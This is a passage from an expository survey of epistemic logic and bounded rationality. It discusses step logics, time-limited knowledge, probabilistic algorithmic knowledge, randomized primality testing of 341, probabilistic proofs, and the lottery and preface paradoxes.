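The number of splits also probably does not measure human effort. A chain of a million conditionals needs no splits, because unit propagation runs through it at level 0. This is reasonable for a computer, which can do it in time proportional to the length of the chain, but no person could do it without effort. Klassen accepts that describing human performance will require a better measure.

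### Beliefs with a clock

Time is a more obvious measure of effort. In 1990 Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis published a family of step logics, in which an agent has a separate set of beliefs at each tick of a clock. In the version they describe in most detail, the agent believes at each tick everything it can derive from its beliefs and observations at the previous tick by applying one rule once. It can apply different rules in parallel.

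Suppose the agent can use resolution, can do one division per tick, and has a rule for repeating what it already believes. Its beliefs about KEY and NUMBER then grow as follows:

| Tick | New beliefs from KEY | New beliefs from NUMBER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The three clauses | n = 341, and the rules of arithmetic |
| 1 | "q or r", "p or r" | 2 does not divide n |
| 2 | r | 3 does not divide n |
| 3 | | 5 does not divide n |
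| 4 | | 7 does not divide n |
| 5 | | n is 11 × 31, so it is composite |

The clock also lets an agent reason about what it does not yet believe. In a well-known example from the computer scientist Robert Moore, a man reasons that he has no older brother because he would know if he had one, and he knows of none. If "know" covers everything his information entails, he may find it very hard to establish that he doesn't know of one. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis take "know" to mean "have already concluded", which he can check at once. Klassen thinks this is too inflexible and suggests the man means that a brother would be obvious to him, but defining "obvious" again requires some measure of effort. The inference depends on how much thinking the agent has done. For example, an agent that assumed it would know if 341 were composite would wrongly conclude at tick 4 that the number is prime.

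Many agents can't apply all their rules at once. Jago's *Rule-based and Resource-bounded* models an agent that applies one rule per cycle and may choose any rule that fits. In his example, a shop's program knows that Jones has spent more than 1,000, and it has rules that make big spenders premium customers and give premium customers 10 per cent off every product. In the first cycle it concludes that Jones is a premium customer. It can then work out the discount on a laptop or on a pair of sunglasses. So it can believe that Jones gets the laptop discount after two cycles, and must believe it after three. Jago proves that agents of this kind can always reach the same beliefs again after making different choices. Since they never drop a belief, the order of inferences affects when they reach a conclusion but does not make any conclusion unreachable.

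Duc, in *Reasoning about Rational, but not Logically Omniscient Agents*, turns the passage of time into a general principle: an agent who knows the premises of a valid inference, and thinks hard enough, will know the conclusion. Write K*A* for "the agent knows *A*" and ⟨F⟩ for "after some course of thought". For modus ponens the principle is then

K*A* ∧ K(*A* → *B*) → ⟨F⟩K*B*.

In Duc's logic, an agent's knowledge at a given moment need not be closed under any non-trivial rule, and an agent may know no logical truths. But Duc proves that if *B* follows from *A* in propositional logic, and neither sentence is about knowledge, then an agent who knows *A* can come to know *B* (⟨F⟩K*B*). In Hintikka's logic, the agent already knows *B* (K*B*). Duc's proof assumes that agents do not forget their premises while they reason. Duc has to restrict this assumption, because "I don't know *B*" can be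 true when someone starts to think and false when they finish.

"After some course of thought" could mean after a second or after a billion years, so Duc adds a time limit in *On the Epistemic Foundations of Agent Theories*, writing Kˣα for "the agent knows α within x units of time". Explicit knowledge is the case where x is 0, and an agent knows α implicitly if it knows α within some number of units. If each division takes one unit, the agent in the table knows within five units that 341 is composite. An agent that happened to try 11 first would find the answer in one unit, but this would not show that it knew the answer within one unit, because Duc requires that the agent can reliably choose a procedure that produces the answer in time.

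The numbers matter because an agent often has to act before it has finished thinking. Information that entails the shortest route doesn't help a travelling salesman if he has to set off before he can work the route out. Duc proposes deriving the numbers from complexity theory. If answering questions of length l takes f(l) steps, and c is a constant that reflects the agent's speed, we can expect an answer within c × f(l) units. *Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) also relates knowledge to an agent's resources, but its budgets limit observations rather than deductions.

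### Omniscience in a weaker logic

In 1986 the computer scientist Moshe Vardi objected to Levesque's logic of explicit belief. Levesque's agents believe every consequence of their beliefs in relevance logic, a system weaker than classical logic, so they can miss some classical consequences. Vardi saw no reason to think that real agents reason perfectly in relevance logic any more than in classical logic. His objection also applies to many later theories and to the deduction model, whose agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs by their own rules.

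If the rules are weakened until an agent's beliefs are not closed under any rule, the agent avoids every form of logical omniscience, but nothing in the theory makes it rational either. Duc calls this a dilemma between logical omniscience and logical ignorance. Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, trace it to the fact that even a very long inference consists of simple steps. If a rational agent must take every simple step open to it, it must also complete every inference, however long.

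Belief levels avoid the dilemma because a limit on splits applies to the whole argument. Suppose an agent has stored four sentences about a key:

- If it is raining, the key is in the coat.
- If it is not raining, the key is in the coat.
- If the key is in the coat and it is a weekday, the key is in the hall.
- If the key is in the coat and it is not a weekday, the key is in the hall.

The agent believes at level 1 that the key is in the coat, by splitting on the rain. It also believes at level 1 that if the key is in the coat, it is in the hall, by splitting on the weekday. It believes that the key is in the hall only at level 2, because that conclusion requires both splits, one inside the other. Its level 1 beliefs are therefore not closed under modus ponens. The agent is not ignorant either, since one more split would give it the conclusion. Vardi's objection still applies at level 0,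 where the agent believes everything that follows by unit propagation.

Duc holds that an agent is rational if it can draw the consequences of its knowledge, whether or not it has done so yet. Artemov and Kuznets reply that such an agent is still omniscient in what it could come to know. Its current knowledge need not be closed under any rule of inference, but by thinking it could reach every consequence of what it knows. In both chess and noughts and crosses, some course of thought leads to a strategy that never loses, so Duc's principle treats the two games alike, even though many adults have found the strategy for noughts and crosses and nobody has found one for chess.

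Knowledge within x units of time should distinguish the two games. Artemov and Kuznets credit Duc with the idea of using complexity theory, but object that he leaves the cost functions unspecified and the logic unfinished. This is a fair criticism of Duc's theory, but not of putting a time limit on belief. The time limit gives definite answers in the table above because we fixed how long a division takes.

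### A complexity test for omniscience

Artemov and Kuznets (2009), in *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem*, test whether a theory of knowledge makes agents omniscient by comparing the length of the claim that someone knows a sentence F with the difficulty of proving F. A theory that passes counts as free of omniscience. It passes the weak version if, whenever "F is known" is valid in the theory, F has a proof whose length is at most a fixed polynomial in the length of that claim. It passes the strong version if an algorithm can construct a proof of F from the claim in polynomial time.

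Hintikka's logic of knowledge almost certainly fails both versions of the test. In its notation, "F is known" is only one symbol longer than F, and the agent knows every formula that is true on every row of its truth table. If the logic passed the weak version, each of these formulas would have a short proof that a computer could check quickly, so NP would equal coNP. If it passed the strong version, a computer could also find the proofs quickly, so P would equal NP. Very few complexity theorists expect either equation to hold.

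To pass the test, Artemov and Kuznets use justification logic, which replaces "F is known" with "t is a justification for F", written t:F. The term t records how the agent reached F. If s justifies "if F then G" and t justifies F, then s·t justifies G. Suppose x, y and z justify the three sentences of KEY in order, and e justifies the logical truth "if p → r, then if q → r, then if p ∨ q, then r". Then ((e·y)·z)·x justifies r, and the term records which sentence the agent used at each of three applications of modus ponens. A longer argument needs a longer term, so a claim to know something difficult is long, and a computer can recover the proof in a reasonable time for a claim of that length.

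They compare the Four Colour Theorem with Fermat's Last Theorem. For the first, the proof checker Coq produced a term that lets another computer verify the result. People could state the second for centuries without being able to prove it. Someone who has only a theorem's statement has nothing from which to recover a proof.

The test is a good way to detect theories that credit agents with knowledge too readily. It is less useful for deciding what a particular agent believes, because it applies only to sentences that the theory can prove. Artemov and Kuznets acknowledge that this restriction makes the test awkward to apply to common logics of belief, in which an agent may believe something false.

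### Contradictions the agent has not found

An agent that does not draw every consequence of its beliefs may not notice that they contradict each other. In *A Closure-Based Semantics for Inconsistency Tolerant Agents*, Gutsche (2026) gives the example of someone who pays €10 a month for a subscription that halves all prices, spends €100 a year on purchases, and believes that the subscription saves money. The purchases would have cost €200 without the subscription, so it saves €100 a year but costs €120. No possible world fits these beliefs, so a possible-worlds model wrongly implies that this person believes everything, when they have just not done the calculation.

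Gutsche gives each agent a belief base and a function that maps any set of sentences to those the agent can infer from it. The function must satisfy three conditions: the result includes the original set, applying the function again adds nothing, and a larger set never yields fewer conclusions. Konolige assumed that agents reason soundly, but Gutsche's functions may be unsound as well as incomplete. Ordinary possible-worlds models are the special case in which every agent's deduction is complete.

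In Gutsche's main example, Alice finds a restaurant cheap. She believes that no restaurant is both cheap and expensive by her own standards, that if she finds a restaurant cheap then Bob does too, and that if Bob finds a restaurant cheap then she finds it expensive. These beliefs are inconsistent. But suppose Alice considers separately how she would classify the restaurant and how Bob would, and makes an inference only if the premises and conclusion all bear on the same question. She concludes that the restaurant is not expensive by her standards and that Bob would find it cheap. She never uses her conclusion about Bob to reclassify the restaurant by her own standards, so she doesn't find the contradiction.

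Belief levels can also represent an agent that hasn't detected a contradiction in its beliefs, but a little more reasoning can make those beliefs useless. Suppose an agent has stored four sentences: the key is in the coat if it is raining, the key is in the coat if it isn't raining, the key is not in the coat if it is a weekday, and the key is not in the coat if it isn't a weekday. At level 0 the agent believes little more than these sentences. At level 1 it considers the cases of rain and no rain separately, finds a contradiction in both, and so believes every sentence. A sensible agent that found the contradiction would give up one of the four sentences, so a theory of limited inference also needs an account of how agents revise their beliefs.

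Gutsche leaves such an account to future work but points to experiments on agents that classify objects differently and have to translate between their categories. Whenever communication failed, the agents changed the translation. If the procedure ensured that they eventually used every translation, their translations always ended up consistent. Agents can apparently remove a contradiction this way without noticing it.

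### Ascribing beliefs to another limited agent

People often work out what someone else believes by imagining themselves in that person's position. Kaplan and Schubert state this as a rule. If Ben believes certain sentences, and Ann's own belief machine would answer "yes" to a further sentence after she told it those sentences, then Ann may conclude that Ben believes the further sentence too. They prove that the rule is sound if Ann and Ben have identical machines that satisfy three conditions:

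- Telling the machine something it already believes does not change what it believes.
- For every state of the machine, some finite series of sentences would give it the same beliefs without making it retract any along the way.
- If a series of sentences causes no retractions, their order makes no difference.

Belief at level 1 violates the condition that telling the machine what it already believes adds no new beliefs. Suppose Ben has stored the four sentences about rain, weekdays and the hall, and both he and Ann reason at level 1. Ann learns that Ben believes "the key is in the coat" and "if the key is in the coat, it is in the hall". She tells her own machine both sentences, gets "the key is in the hall" by unit propagation, and wrongly ascribes this belief to Ben. Ann needed no split because she started with both sentences, but Ben needed a split to derive each one from his stored sentences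 and cannot combine them at level 1.

Two agents with the same information, rules and time can still be wrong about each other's beliefs if they use different strategies. Suppose Ann and Ben each test whether 341 is prime. Ann divides by the primes from 2 upwards, while Ben starts at 17 and works down. After three divisions, Ann has tried 2, 3 and 5 and has no opinion. Ben has tried 17, 13 and 11, so he believes that the number is composite. If each assumes that the other reasons in the same way, Ann will wrongly think that Ben has no opinion, and Ben will wrongly think that Ann believes the number is composite.

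In *Reasoning about other agents' beliefs under bounded resources*, Alechina, Logan and colleagues develop a logic for limited agents that reason about one another, and identify incorrect belief ascription as a problem. Waiting longer would correct Ann's and Ben's mistakes, but agents with limited memory as well as limited computing power may ascribe beliefs incorrectly even in the long run, for example because one has discarded a sentence that the other kept. The remedy is to ascribe a reasoning strategy as well as beliefs. An agent that knows which inferences another agent prefers to make will eventually ascribe the right beliefs to it.

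Agents can also differ in how many layers of belief about belief they can handle. Arthaud and Rinard (2023), in *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic*, study this limit using the muddy children puzzle. Several children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone knows if she is muddy. If two children are muddy, neither can answer the first time. Each then reasons that if she were clean, the other would have seen no mud and answered at once, so she must be muddy. With three muddy children, each has to consider what a second child would infer about a third.

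Arthaud and Rinard prove that when k children are muddy, a child can solve the puzzle only if she can handle at least k − 1 layers and knows that she can. To guarantee that she solves it, they also assume that she knows of another child who can handle at least k − 2 layers, and they make similar assumptions about what that child knows of the others. Without such knowledge, she cannot tell whether another child is silent because he sees mud on her forehead or because he could not follow the reasoning.

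## When inference is random

Ann and Ben reached different conclusions about 341 because they tried its possible divisors in different orders. An agent that picks divisors at random can likewise reach different conclusions on different runs, even with the same information, rules and time. To say what such an agent believes, we need a model of belief that allows for chance and a rule for deriving beliefs from random answers.

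### Algorithmic knowledge

In 1994 Halpern, Yoram Moses and Vardi proposed defining what an agent explicitly knows by an algorithm. The algorithm takes a sentence and the agent's local state, meaning the information the agent has at hand, and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent has algorithmic knowledge of the sentence if and only if the answer is "Yes". The definition doesn't require the algorithm to be right, so Pucella remarks in *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* that it arguably provides belief. The framework is broad enough to cover Levesque's explicit belief, Konolige's deduction model and step logic, so it implies almost nothing about how an agent's beliefs relate to one another. For example, an algorithm may return "Yes" for p and for "if p then r", but "?" for r.

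The definition works only if the algorithm is deterministic. The agent that has time to try only one random candidate divisor of 341 finds a factor on one run in seven. Before it picks the candidate, the statement "the agent knows that 341 is composite" has no truth value.

Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, considered giving such statements a probability instead of a truth value, but could not find a satisfactory way to handle statements joined by "and". Suppose the agent uses the same draw to answer "Is 341 composite?" and "Is 341 divisible by 11?", and each question gets a "Yes" with probability 1/7. The probability that both do is also 1/7, because the draw that produces one "Yes" also produces the other. Multiplying the two probabilities would incorrectly give 1/49.

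They solve this by making the coin tosses part of the state. A state is now a pair (s, v), where s contains the facts and the agents' information, and v lists the outcomes of every toss the agents' algorithms might use. Once v is fixed, the algorithm is deterministic, so "the agent knows A" is either true or false at each pair. The probability that the agent knows A in s is the total probability of the lists v that lead to a "Yes". For the agent with one division, v selects one of seven divisors, and the agent knows that 341 is composite only if v selects 11. "And" is no longer a problem, because we can add up the probabilities of the lists that lead to a "Yes" on both questions.

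Halpern and Pucella suggest reading "the agent knows A" at (s, v) as "the algorithm would answer 'Yes' if it ran in s with the tosses v". This is a version of the access account of belief in which access depends partly on luck.

Some random algorithms can fail to answer but never answer wrongly. Halpern and Pucella give the example of an eavesdropper who guesses encryption keys. The eavesdropper gets a message only by guessing its key correctly, so the algorithm is sound. If there are N possible keys, K of them are in use in the intercepted messages, and the eavesdropper tries r at random, the probability that guessing helps is less than 1 − e^(−2rK/N). With a million guesses, 10 keys in use and 2⁶⁴ possible keys, this bound is about one in a trillion. A "Yes" is harder to interpret when it comes from an algorithm that is sometimes wrong.

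### A "Yes" as evidence

Suppose Bob knows that a coin is either fair or double-headed, and tests it with one toss. His algorithm answers "Yes" to "Is it double-headed?" if the coin lands heads. The probability of a "Yes" is 1 if the coin is double-headed and 1/2 if it is fair. Bob wants to know how probable it is that the coin is double-headed given a "Yes", which also depends on how probable it was before the toss. If he took the coin from a jar where one coin in a thousand has two heads, a "Yes" raises the probability only from 0.001 to about 0.002.

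Often there is no obvious prior, meaning a probability for the sentence before the test. Halpern and Pucella therefore treat a "Yes" as evidence and measure its weight without a prior. The weight a "Yes" gives to A is

P("Yes" if A is true) / [P("Yes" if A is true) + P("Yes" if A is false)].

For Bob, this is 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3. It is not the probability that the coin is double-headed, although the two are equal if the prior is 1/2.

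We rarely know the two probabilities in the formula exactly, but we may know bounds on them. Halpern and Pucella call an algorithm (α, β)-reliable for A if it answers "Yes" with probability at least α when A is true and at most β when A is false. A "Yes" from such an algorithm gives A a weight of at least α/(α + β), unless α and β are both 0. To prove this, let x be the probability of a "Yes" if A is true, and y the probability if A is false.

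1. By reliability, x ≥ α and β ≥ y, so xβ ≥ αy.
2. Adding xα to both sides gives x(α + β) ≥ α(x + y).
3. Dividing by (α + β)(x + y) gives x/(x + y) ≥ α/(α + β).

A (1, 1/2)-reliable algorithm therefore gives a weight of at least 2/3, and a (0.999, 0.001)-reliable one gives at least 0.999. If the weight is w and the prior is p, Bayes' rule gives the probability of A after the "Yes" as

wp / [wp + (1 − w)(1 − p)].

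With w = 0.999 and p = 0.01, this is about 0.91. With p = 0.0001, it is only about 0.09, so A is still probably false after a "Yes" from an algorithm that is almost always right. If the agent has no prior, Halpern and Pucella suggest using the formula in reverse, to find the prior it would need. An agent that will act on A only if its probability is at least 0.9 can ask whether it is willing to assume a prior of at least 0.01.

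### Testing 341 and searching for a counterexample

The best-known random test for primes comes from Gary Miller and Michael Rabin, and its exact conditions are in the online encyclopedia MathWorld. To test 341, an agent subtracts 1 and halves the result until it is odd, which gives 340, 170 and 85. The agent then picks a base *a* at random from 1 to 340 and divides *a*⁸⁵ by 341. If the remainder is 1 or 340, the number passes. Otherwise, the agent squares the remainder and divides by 341 again. The number passes if the new remainder is 340 and fails otherwise.

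Every prime passes with every base, so a failure proves that the number is composite. With base 2, the remainder of 2⁸⁵ is 32, and the remainder of 32² is 1, so 341 fails. It can't be prime because it divides 32² − 1 = 31 × 33 but divides neither 31 nor 33. The base 2 is called a witness. But a composite number can also pass. With base 4, the remainder of 4⁸⁵ is 1, so an agent that happens to pick 4 would wrongly conclude that 341 is prime.

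Working through the possible remainders shows that 341 passes with 50 of the 340 bases. One round is therefore wrong with probability 50/340, or about 0.147. If the agent runs five independent rounds and answers "prime" only if the number passes all of them, it is wrong with probability 0.147⁵, or about 0.00007. The error is one-sided because an answer of "composite" is never wrong.

According to a theorem in the textbook section *Strong Pseudoprimes*, an odd composite number *n* passes with at most (*n* − 1)/4 of the bases from 1 to *n* − 1. For 341 the limit is 85 bases, and it actually passes with 50. So one round of the test is (1, 1/4)-reliable for "*n* is prime", whatever *n* is. Halpern and Pucella use a weaker theorem, that at least half the bases are witnesses, so they call the test (1, 1/2)-reliable and give a "Yes" a weight of at least 2/3. With the stronger theorem, the weight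 is at least 4/5.

This guarantee depends on choosing the bases at random. MathWorld reports that 3,215,031,751 is composite but passes the test with bases 2, 3, 5 and 7. An agent that always used those four bases would get that number wrong every time. With four random bases, the probability of error is at most 1 in 256 for every composite number.

An agent can also test what KEY entails by random sampling. It makes up to five random draws, each from all three rows that satisfy KEY, and checks whether a sentence is true in the row it draws. If it finds a row where the sentence is false, it answers "No". If it finds none in five draws, it answers "Yes". It always answers "Yes" for r, which is true in all three rows. KEY does not entail "not both p and q", which says that the key is not both in the drawer and in the coat, because the coat might be in the drawer. But this sentence is false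 in only one of the three rows, so the agent wrongly answers "Yes" with probability (2/3)⁵, or about 0.13.

| | NUMBER: is n prime? | KEY: does it entail "not both p and q"? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | No | No |
| Probability of a wrong "Yes" after one round | 0.147 | 0.67 |
| Probability of a wrong "Yes" after five rounds | 0.00007 | 0.13 |
| Can "No" be wrong? | Never | Never |
| Highest possible error in one round, for any question of this kind | 1/4 | No limit below 1 |

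With only three rows, the agent would do better to check them all. Sampling is useful when there are too many rows to check, but then it has no guarantee like the one for primes. If a sentence is false in one row out of a billion, five draws will almost certainly miss it. The best general value for β is then close to 1, so a "Yes" has a weight of little more than 1/2. Finding even one row that satisfies a large knowledge base can also be very hard, because the problem is NP-complete.

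### Worlds where 341 is prime

The weight of a "Yes" depends on how probable that answer is if the number is prime and how probable it is if the number is composite. This causes a problem for an agent that knows which number it is testing. If an agent has NUMBER, n is 341 in all its open worlds, and 341 is composite in every possible world. So n is prime in none of the agent's open worlds, and the weight for "n is prime" is 0 whatever the algorithm answers. If the number were prime, the weight would be 1 whatever the algorithm answers. Halpern and Pucella point out that the framework already assumes the agent is logically omniscient, so the test is not needed.

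They adopt Hintikka's remedy, which is to let the agent treat some logically impossible worlds as open. The agent has one open world where 341 is prime and others where it is composite, one for each number of witnesses above half the bases. The world where 341 is prime is impossible, and so is every world with the wrong number of witnesses. The agent can't exclude the worlds with the wrong number, because we used the factors of 341 to find the right one. In this model, a "Yes" gives "prime" a weight of at least 2/3, and a "No" reduces that weight to 0.

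In their paper on logical omniscience, Halpern and Pucella describe how impossible worlds can break the usual laws of probability. If an agent gives some probability to a world where both a sentence and its negation are true, the probabilities of the two can add up to more than 1. If neither is true there, they can add up to less than 1. Equivalent sentences can also have different probabilities. Without further restrictions, the only law that always holds is that a sentence's probability lies between 0 and 1. Models based on awareness keep the usual laws, but they would give "341 is prime" a probability of 0 from the start, so they can't describe someone who is unsure whether it is prime.

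It is also unclear which impossible worlds to include. If multiplication works normally in the world where 341 is prime, 11 × 31 is 341 there, and an agent that looked closely would notice the contradiction. Halpern and Pucella suggest that people describe worlds without filling in such details. For three numbers whose status the agent doesn't know, they would include eight worlds, one for each combination of prime and composite. A simple test then removes the worlds the agent can recognise as impossible, and removes more as the agent puts in more effort.

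This suggestion also reduces the first drawback. In each of the eight worlds, every number is either prime or composite and never both, so the two probabilities still add up to 1. The agent loses only the connection between being prime and having no factors, which is exactly what someone who hasn't done the calculation is missing.

### Whether a random test can justify belief

An agent that gets "prime" from fifty rounds of the test has a probability of error below one in 10³⁰. Yet mathematicians do not accept such a result as establishing that a number is prime. Philosophers call this kind of result a probabilistic proof and have argued about whether it makes sense for mathematicians to refuse it.

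Fallis (2002), in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, looks for an aim connected with truth and knowledge that would explain why mathematicians refuse to accept the random test as a proof, and finds none. Avoiding error doesn't explain it, because people and machines also make mistakes in deductive proofs. Testing a 20-digit prime by trial division can take over 450 million divisions, while twenty rounds of the random test take fewer than three thousand multiplications. The shorter procedure leaves fewer chances for mistakes, and adding rounds makes the risk of unlucky bases as small as we like. So the random test can be more reliable overall than trial division, which mathematicians do accept as a proof.

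Fallis argues that mathematicians may take a long time to find and correct the mistakes in a deductive proof, or may never do so. They took eleven years to find the error in Alfred Kempe's supposed proof of the four-colour theorem. Two groups of topologists once proved results that contradicted each other, and nobody could find a mistake in either proof. In *more on probabilistic proofs*, a message to a mailing list, Fallis was inclined to say that the *Annals of Mathematics* ought to publish results confirmed by probabilistic proofs.

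Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, grants Fallis these points but points out that probabilistic proofs, unlike ordinary ones, are not transferable. A proof is transferable if an expert can become convinced of its conclusion just by considering its steps, without trusting its author. Suppose someone reports that 341 passes with bases 4, 16, 64, 256 and 337. A reader can check that each of these claims is true. But the report is good evidence that 341 is prime only if its author chose the bases at random, and nothing in the list shows that. These five are among the 50 bases for which 341 passes even though it is composite.

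Publishing a standard list of bases would not solve the problem, because an author could search for a composite number that passes the test with all of them, as 3,215,031,751 does with 2, 3, 5 and 7. Easwaran argues that readers who repeated the test with bases they picked themselves would have their own evidence, but they would not have received the author's proof. Other sciences accept experiments on similar terms, and Easwaran leaves open whether mathematicians should too.

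This is a convincing account of why journals reject probabilistic proofs, but it gives an agent no reason to doubt a test it ran itself. Easwaran says that transferability matters to a community but not to an individual deciding what to believe. Easwaran also calculates how many rounds are enough for the individual. If the agent believes a sentence when its probability is at least 1 − ε, the test's probability of wrongly passing a composite number must be no more than ε × P(prime)/P(composite). About one 400-digit number in 920 is prime. An agent that starts from this figure and wants to be 99.9999 per cent sure needs only 15 rounds.

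Hamami, in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, objects that such an agent still doesn't know that the number is prime. If it did, it could deduce that no base is a witness, including the bases it hasn't tried. Hamami compares this to an urn whose balls are either all white or more than three-quarters black. After a long series of white draws, it is extremely probable that all the balls are white. Most philosophers say that you can't know a lottery ticket will lose just because the odds are against it, and Hamami thinks that you likewise can't know that the next ball won't be black or that an untried base isn't a witness. Hamami concludes that the agent knows only that the number is very probably prime.

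Easwaran distinguishes the test from a lottery. The odds against a ticket are the same whether or not it will win, but the test would very probably have given a different answer if the number had been composite. Hamami accepts this distinction for "the number is prime" but not for "this untried base is not a witness", because the agent would still believe the second claim if the base were a witness.

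Hamami also draws on the philosopher Martin Smith's idea that evidence justifies a belief only if the belief's being false would call for an explanation. If trial division indicates that 341 is prime, someone has made a mistake. But there may have been no mistake if 341 passes five random rounds, since this happens about once in 14,500 attempts. This difference probably should not matter to an agent that only wants to be right. Requiring an explanation for every error would favour a long calculation with a substantial risk of slips over a random test with a negligible risk of bad luck. Hamami limits the argument to knowledge and allows that a probabilistic proof may justify belief.

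### Four rules for belief

An agent whose inference is random can believe whatever a single run of its procedure returns, or whatever most runs return. We can also say that it believes a sentence if the procedure is likely enough to answer "Yes", whatever it has answered so far. Or the agent can have only a credence, which it adjusts after each answer. The table applies these rules to the same two questions, with one base or one draw per run.

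| Rule | Is 341 prime? | Does KEY entail "not both p and q"? |
|---|---|---|
| Believe on one run | Wrong with probability 0.147 | Wrong with probability 0.67 |
| Believe on a majority of five runs | Wrong with probability 0.025 | Wrong with probability 0.79 |
| Believe if the probability of "Yes" is above 0.9 | Does not believe it | Does not believe it |
| Hold only a credence | 0 after any "No", 0.998 after five "Yes" answers | 0 after any "No", 0.88 after five "Yes" answers |

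Believing the answer from a single run fits the definition of algorithmic knowledge most closely. If the agent stores its first answer, it has a settled belief that may be wrong. If it runs the test again whenever someone asks, its answers can conflict. For example, if it picks a new base for each question, it will answer "Yes" to both "Is 341 prime?" and "Is 341 composite?" about one time in eight. Halpern and Pucella describe algorithms that avoid this by respecting negation: given the same coin tosses, they answer the second question by reversing their answer to the first. The agent may still reason from a wrong answer, and such errors can build up over a chain of inferences.

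Taking a majority works well when either answer may be wrong. Suppose an algorithm is (3/4, 1/4)-reliable, the standard that computer scientists set for a class of random algorithms called BPP. A majority of five runs reduces the highest probability of error from 25 per cent to about 10 per cent, and more runs reduce it further. But when only a "Yes" can be wrong, a majority vote ignores useful information, because it can return "Yes" even after two runs have proved that the answer is "No". For 341, a majority of five is wrong about 370 times as often as requiring all five answers to be "Yes". For KEY, a majority vote is wrong more often than a single run, because each draw has a two-thirds chance of missing the counterexample, so extra draws make a wrong majority more likely.

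If belief is defined by the probability of a "Yes", it no longer depends on luck. For primes this definition is always correct, since the probability is 1 for every prime and at most 1/4 for every odd composite number. But the agent would count as believing the truth about every odd number before testing any of them, which is logical omniscience about primes. With KEY, a threshold of 0.9 gives the right result only because the knowledge base is small. In a base with a hundred equally likely rows, a sentence that is false in one of them would count as believed. Raising the threshold to 1 would fix this, but the agent would then believe exactly what its base entails, which is implicit belief. The rule describes a procedure better than it describes what an agent has concluded. The agent can't observe the probability and can only estimate it from repeated runs.

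An agent that has only a credence makes the best use of its answers. Of the 450 odd three-digit numbers, 143 are prime, so the agent might start with a credence of 0.32 that 341 is prime. Given the general limit of 1/4 on the chance of a wrong "Yes", one "Yes" raises this credence to at least 0.65 and five raise it to at least 0.998, while a single "No" reduces it to 0. The figure of 0.88 for KEY assumes a prior of 1/2 and uses the fact that any sentence KEY does not entail is false in at least one of its three rows. Unlike the majority rule, updating a credence treats a "No" as proof, and unlike the threshold on "Yes", it depends on what the agent has found out so far.

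The agent needs a prior, and if it knows which number it is testing, its credences also need some form of impossible worlds. A credence of 0.998 also doesn't settle whether the agent believes that 341 is prime. To give a plain answer or store a sentence for later use, the agent still needs a threshold. The right threshold depends on how harmful a mistake would be and how useful another round of testing would be.

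## How errors add up over a chain of inferences

An agent that accepts sentences at a small risk of error will usually combine them in later reasoning, and the risks build up. If each step of a 100-step argument is right with probability 0.99 and the steps fail independently, the probability that every step is right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

Steps often don't fail independently, since one misreading can spoil several of them. However the failures are related, the probability that at least one step is wrong is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. The sum can overstate the risk because it counts a run with two wrong steps twice. It is exact if no two steps ever fail in the same run. At the other extreme, the steps all fail together or not at all. The table gives the probability that every step is right.

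| | Errors never coincide | Errors are independent | Errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps at 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 100 steps at 0.99 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 100 steps at 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |

An agent that knows only how reliable its steps are can count on no more than the values in the first column. But it can sometimes make each step more reliable with little extra computation. Suppose an agent runs five rounds of the random prime test on each of 1,000 odd numbers. A composite number passes all five with probability at most 1/1,024, so the upper bound on the probability of at least one mistake is nearly 1. With ten rounds per number, the bound falls below 0.001.

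A wrong step doesn't always lead to a wrong conclusion. If an agent adds 100 numbers just to learn whether the total is odd or even, a second error can cancel the first. With 1 per cent of steps wrong, only 37 per cent of runs are free of errors, but the agent gets the right answer on about 57 per cent, which is not far above the 50 per cent it would get by guessing.

### Believing each conclusion but not all of them

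The simplest way to get beliefs from credences is to set a threshold, so that an agent believes a sentence if and only if its credence in that sentence is at least, say, 0.9. If A entails B, B is true in every world where A is, so a coherent agent's credence in B is at least its credence in A. Belief above a threshold is therefore closed under entailment from a single premise. It is not closed under conjunction, because an agent with credence 0.95 in each of ten independent conclusions believes each of them but has credence of only about 0.60 that all ten are true.

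The same thing can happen with KEY. Suppose an agent has these credences:

- 0.45 that the key is in the drawer, and in the house
- 0.40 that it is in the coat, and in the house
- 0.05 that it is in the drawer, but someone has moved the drawer out of the house
- 0.05 that it is in the coat, but the coat is outside
- 0.05 that it is in neither place, and outside

Each sentence of KEY is false in exactly one of the last three cases, so the agent has a credence of 0.95 in each sentence and believes all three. It has a credence of only 0.85 in r, so it does not believe that the key is in the house. The agent has enough time and rules to go through the whole proof by cases, and it can do so and still be right to withhold belief.

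Henry Kyburg turned this gap into a paradox in 1961, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* (2006) recounts. In a lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, an agent whose threshold for belief is 0.99 may believe of each ticket that it will lose. The agent also believes that one ticket will win. If it may join its beliefs with "and", it ends up believing that every ticket will lose and that one won't. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because a larger lottery produces the same contradiction.

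David Makinson's preface paradox of 1965 doesn't depend on a threshold for belief. An author has checked and believes each claim in their book. But the author knows that other careful authors have made mistakes, and so believes that at least one of the claims is false. These beliefs cannot all be true, yet each seems reasonable.

The encyclopedia adds a version about logic. A student ticks 100 sentences on a list of logical truths and contradictions, believes each one, and also believes that at least one is wrong. If all 100 are logical truths, so is their conjunction, and the modest belief that denies it is a contradiction. If any of the 100 is wrong, the student already believes a contradiction. This makes modesty look irrational, but only if the modest belief is about the sentences themselves. The student could instead believe "I have ticked at least one contradiction on this sheet", which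 is an ordinary factual claim and might well be true.

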